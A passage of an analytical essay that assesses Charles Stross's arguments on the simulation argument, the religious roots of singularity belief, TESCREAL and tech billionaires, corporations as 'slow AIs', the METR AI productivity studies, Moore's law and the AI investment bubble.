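A billion simulated histories is a modest number on Bostrom's assumptions. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. One such machine could simulate a billion histories in under twenty minutes. A single hobbyist could run them, without any serious focus on us from the machine's owners.

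Hanson made this point without the arithmetic. He agreed that only a tiny fraction of our distant descendants would want to simulate us, but said the key question was how that fraction, multiplied by their vast number, compared with the number of people who had actually lived. Moravec had made the point before either of them. At the end of *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the essay that Stross quoted against uploading, he argued that future minds would replay our whole history many times even if they spent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of their energy on the human past.

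Still, a small fraction of a vast number is not always large. Nobody knows f or N, and f could be zero. Stross's suspicion is a version of the second of Bostrom's three possibilities, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, describes as a "strong convergence" in which almost all mature civilisations lose interest. In 2003, Bostrom had suggested that such civilisations might learn nothing from simulating us, might have more efficient ways to enjoy themselves, or might come to think it wrong. Stross shared this last worry when he asked whether simulating a world that contains a genocide would itself be genocide. But an ethical consensus wouldn't be enough, because somebody would also have to stop the dissenters. Stross may be right that f is low enough, but our being primitive doesn't explain why practically every civilisation would end up the same way.

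### What the inmates can't test

Stross's other complaint was that the idea seems "unfalsifiable, at least by the inmates (us)". This is a fair complaint about the claim that we live in a simulation. Bostrom says the simulators could fill in microscopic detail whenever somebody was about to look, and if anyone noticed a mistake, they could edit that person's memory or rewind a few seconds and try again. Failing to find glitches therefore couldn't rule out such a simulation. Moravec also thought there was no way to tell from the inside.

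The complaint has less force against Bostrom's argument, because evidence can bear on its premises and on which of the three possibilities is true. If neuroscientists found that no computer could reproduce what makes a brain conscious, the argument would fail. If people began running ancestor simulations, this would be strong evidence against the first two possibilities and would leave the third. Until then, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly equally among the three. He also thought that living in a simulation should not stop anyone from making plans for tomorrow, which is close to Stross's practical advice.

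Rationalist commenters asked why the essay discussed the simulation argument at all. One thought Stross was largely right about it, but knew of nobody who treated it as a reason to expect a singularity soon. Another guessed that Stross was attacking a package of beliefs, and included this one because the same people tended to talk about it. That is the most likely explanation, since the simulation argument is almost independent of whether a singularity will happen. Bostrom's argument works equally well if our descendants need hundreds of thousands of years to build their computers, so even a proof that no AI takeoff will ever happen would not refute it.

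Bostrom does mention one connection. If a simulated civilisation built enormous computers of its own, the simulation might need too much computing power to keep running. We could then expect the simulators to switch us off just as we were about to reach that stage.

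## Belief in the singularity and the economics of AI

About a week after the 2011 essay, Stross published a follow-up about where the idea of a singularity came from. In much of his later writing on the subject, he similarly asks why people believe in the singularity and who profits from the belief, and spends less time on whether it will happen.

### Fyodorov and the extropians

The follow-up, "Federov's Rapture" (July 2011), is about Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. In the passage that Boing Boing reproduced, Stross explains that Fyodorov thought evolution was leading humanity towards perfection, and that death was the biggest sign of how imperfect it still was. Fyodorov wanted everyone to unite against death, become immortal, and resurrect the dead to be immortal too. This would overcrowd the Earth, so people would have to settle the oceans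 and space. Stross asks whether transhumanism is a secular theory or a bizarre offshoot of Russian Christianity, and whether that should affect our view of its validity, but leaves readers to decide.

In the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, several readers called the post guilt by association. One asked whether all geometers had to be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. Another traced the Enlightenment back to Martin Luther, who wrote viciously about the Jews, and mockingly concluded that anyone who claims the Enlightenment's heritage is an antisemite. A more patient reader said that Fyodorov's religion would matter only if modern transhumanists shared his mistakes.

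An idea's religious ancestry doesn't make it false. Vinge's forecast depends on whether machines can design better machines, and Fyodorov's theology has no bearing on that. But ancestry can help explain why people hold a belief more firmly than the evidence warrants. To make that case, Stross would have to show that the believers are overconfident and that they inherited their confidence from the religious source. He would also have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the wish to avoid death, which most people have without Fyodorov's influence.

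Stross called Fyodorov a taproot of extropian thought, but this influence is poorly documented. Fyodorov's connection with Soviet spaceflight is clearer, because he influenced the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who knew him in Moscow as a young man. The Space Review reports a talk in which Stross joked that a Soviet "religious imperative" and American manifest destiny together make "a very heady brew". Most of the extropians, however, were American. One later critic from the rationalist community knew of no evidence that cosmism, the movement that grew out of Fyodorov's ideas, had influenced them, and thought the two had developed in parallel. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, but this shows only that a transhumanist adopted the name long after the extropian movement began. Cosmism may plausibly have reached the extropians indirectly, through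 science fiction about space, but Stross would need to trace that route.

A month later, in a guest post on Stross's blog, *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, Karl Schroeder (2011) explained belief in the singularity without tracing it to a founder. He called the singularity the new "default future", meaning the one everybody assumes will happen. His example of planning for a default future is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940. He wrote that the singularity had started as a shocking alternative to orthodoxy and had become the orthodoxy. Its assumptions about exponential growth, Moore's law and computing also reinforced one another, so it was hard to dislodge by disputing any one of them.

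Schroeder therefore proposed a full set of rival assumptions, which he called the Rewilding. In that future, intelligence is not the main driver of change, and technology advances by becoming more like nature. He admitted that all of this could be wrong, since his aim was to give planners a second future to consider. Considering a second future is sensible, but it is no reason to think the singularity less likely. Beliefs that support one another aren't suspect for that reason alone, because the parts of a good theory also support one another.

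### Billionaires and the Torment Nexus

By 2023, Stross was writing about people with the money to act on such beliefs. That November he gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus" (*Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future*, 2023). The title refers to a joke by the writer and game designer Alex Blechman, in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a tech company proudly announces that it has built one. Stross apologised for his part in "the silicon valley oligarchy's rise to power" (quoted in Werdmuller, 2023) and said that the billionaires had read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

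Stross called their ideology TESCREAL, an acronym coined by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the people of the far future. In his *Scientific American* essay "Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction …", Stross described TESCREAL as "essentially a theological program" and wrote that cosmism's promise of a destiny among the stars gives billionaires "an appealing justification for self-enrichment". In an interview marking twenty years of *Accelerando*, he told AFP that TESCREAL is what happens when bright, technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion".

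Stross gives many examples of science fiction's influence. Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars and lands his rockets on barges named after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novels, which are set in a socialist utopia. Mark Zuckerberg has, in Stross's word, "blown" $10 billion trying to build the Metaverse from Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*. This example weakens the claim about self-enrichment, because such an expensive failure suggests that Zuckerberg sincerely liked the idea and wasn't using it as a cover for greed.

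Noah Smith, an economics blogger, replied in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*. He took seriously the idea that rich people misread dystopias, since Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* as a warning about bond trading and then heard from fans who wanted to become bond traders. But he noticed that Stross shifts to a very different argument. Much of the Scientific American essay is about the politics of the genre. John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding Science Fiction* for over three decades, was a racist, and Stross finds elitism, eugenics and colonialism throughout the stories that today's billionaires grew up with. If he is right, the billionaires understood those stories and agreed with them rather than misreading them.

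Stross can hold both views if he applies them to different books. *Snow Crash* is a dystopia, while plenty of stories about settling Mars favour doing so. But then the Torment Nexus joke fits only some of his cases, and he can't blame fiction for all of them. A physicist, Gerard O'Neill, drew up the best-known 1970s plans for the orbital habitats that Jeff Bezos favours, and Vinge took up the idea of self-improving machines from a mathematician, I. J. Good.

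The influence may also run the other way. In *The Looting of Science Fiction*, Rubin (2026) recommends an Aeon essay in which Ali Rıza Taşkale argues that tech leaders have merely imposed their own politics on stories of a better future. On that account, Musk would want much the same things even if he had never read a novel, and Stross bears less responsibility for those aims.

The acronym also covers both people who want to build superhuman AI quickly and people who are terrified of it, so you can't infer much about what somebody wants done from their membership in the bundle. This is a serious drawback, because Gebru and Torres call the bundle one of the ideologies driving the race to build such AI. The LessWrong thread about Fyodorov had already covered a paper in which Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord accused believers in the singularity of fideism, the view that faith doesn't need reasons.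 A reader answered that most believers think they need evidence and think they have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong". The same answer applies to Stross's version of the comparison with religion, since showing that believers are wrong still requires looking at the evidence.

### Corporations as slow AIs

Stross had earlier given a different explanation of why billionaires worry about AI. He presented it in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, his December 2017 keynote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Leipzig. According to Boing Boing's (2017) summary, he argued that corporations are "slow AIs" that people built to maximise one kind of growth, and that they put this growth above every moral consideration. In his view, the tech billionaires who nominally command these companies can't fully control them, and they project their fear of this onto computers.

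A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *Dude you broke the future* doubted the comparison of corporations to a paperclip maximiser, the imaginary AI that turns everything into paper clips. The commenter argued that corporations adapt to the customers, competitors and governments around them, while the maximiser pursues an arbitrary goal without outside feedback. This isn't quite right, because a paperclip maximiser would pay close attention to the world in order to make more paper clips. Feedback would change its methods but not its goal. Still, the commenter was right that the two differ, since a corporation consists of people who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit, and it works slowly enough for a government to outlaw what it is doing.

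Those differences make a fast AI more worrying than a slow one. If companies can do great harm despite employing people with consciences, software that does the same job without such people could do worse. So even if Stross is right that billionaires are projecting, their fear may be justified.

The analogy also undermines his own 2011 reassurance that machines built to serve us would be dangerous only if we had self-destructive impulses. A corporation has no consciousness or drives of its own, and its founders set it up to serve them, but by 2017 Stross thought it could still escape the control of the people in charge.

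### Barnum's Law of CEOs

"Barnum's Law of CEOs", a December 2025 post on Stross's blog, *Charlie's Diary*, tries to explain why executives order their staff to use language models. He quotes a survey of roughly 7,000 professionals in which 87% of executives used AI at work, against 57% of managers and 27% of employees. Stross attributes to Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, the view that junior people should make most decisions and only the disputes they can't settle should reach the chief executive. A chief executive therefore spends much of the day judging between arguments. Stross argues that language models are very good at producing plausible arguments, so executives mistake this for intelligence and conclude that anyone who isn't using the models must be lazy or a Luddite.

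Stross calls this a hypothesis, and the survey supports it only modestly. Dayforce, which sells human resources software, commissioned the survey, and the figures show how many people use AI but not why. Executives also spend much of their time reading and writing documents, so they may use language models more because the models suit their work better.

Stross was much surer that "we know that LLMs reduce programmer productivity". He based this on a study from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had cut their time by 20%. For the study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and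 the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%.

The random assignment makes this good evidence about those programmers with those tools. However, they knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to contribute, and the tools dated from early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported on a larger follow-up in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld tasks they might have had to do without it. Stross's general claim was therefore too strong when he made it, and the newer results suggest that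 AI speeds up programmers' work.

The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is still striking, and it supports Stross's suspicion that people are poor judges of whether these tools help them. But it counts against blaming the chief executive's job for such misjudgments, because the programmers were also wrong, even though they were writing code with the results in front of them rather than settling disputes between business units.

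### Moore's law and computing power

Stross also thinks computer hardware is running out of room to improve. Many forecasts of a singularity have relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In "The pivot", an October 2025 post, Stross wrote that the law had been "on its death bed for over a decade". A month earlier, he had dated the start of the slowdown to about 2002 and described only limited gains since then, mainly from parallelism (doing many calculations at once).

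Shrinking transistors has become harder and more expensive, and the speed of a single processor core no longer rises as it did in the 1990s. But neural networks consist largely of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, so parallel hardware suits them well.

Moore's law also describes only how many transistors fit on one chip, and total computing power rises when companies buy more chips. If a company doubles its stock of chips every year, after four years it has sixteen times as much computing power, even if the chips haven't improved. Over the same period, Moore's law would multiply the number of transistors on each chip by four. Total computing power could therefore keep growing after chips stopped improving, for as long as somebody paid for more of them.

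Under Moore's law, buyers got more computing power for the same money every couple of years. Growth that depends on buying more chips needs a larger budget each year. This matters for the singularity because such growth can stop when the money runs out, well before it reaches a physical limit.

### Is it a bubble?

Stross expects investment in AI to dry up. In September 2025 he called OpenAI and Anthropic "dot-com 3.0" and said they had no clear path to profitability. In "The pivot" he predicted a collapse that would make those of 2000 and 2008 "look like storms in a teacup".

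Stross thought hype over AI data centres was propping up the share price of the chip designer Nvidia, demand for fossil fuels, and a commercial property market that had lost tenants to home working. He gave readers a reason to be suspicious, but he didn't compare the AI companies' revenue with their costs in these posts, so readers can't judge from them how big a crash to expect.

AI could be very capable and still be slow to produce profits, because companies take time to reorganise their work. Competition can also force them to pass savings on to their customers, so AI could be extremely useful and add little to anyone's profits. Missing profits would therefore be a reason to doubt that investors will get their money back, but only weak evidence about what AI can do.

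Stross tends to treat these questions as one, and his two comparisons for the boom show why he should separate them. He likened AI data centres to Bored Apes, digital collectibles that people bought mainly to resell and that had little use once their price collapsed. His other comparison is to the dot-com crash, which also ruined many investors, but the web kept growing, and people went on to do most of the things the failed companies had promised. If AI is dot-com 3.0, a crash would show that people paid too much too early.

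Stross predicts that people will end up running language models on their own hardware, to the limited extent that the models are useful. That would be terrible for anyone who had financed a data centre, but it would happen only if the models were good enough to be worth running at home.

A crash could still delay a singularity. Labs that hope to use AI to build better AI need enormous amounts of computing power, and investors pay for much of it in advance. If investors pulled out, the labs would have to fund their research from customer revenue, and progress would probably slow.
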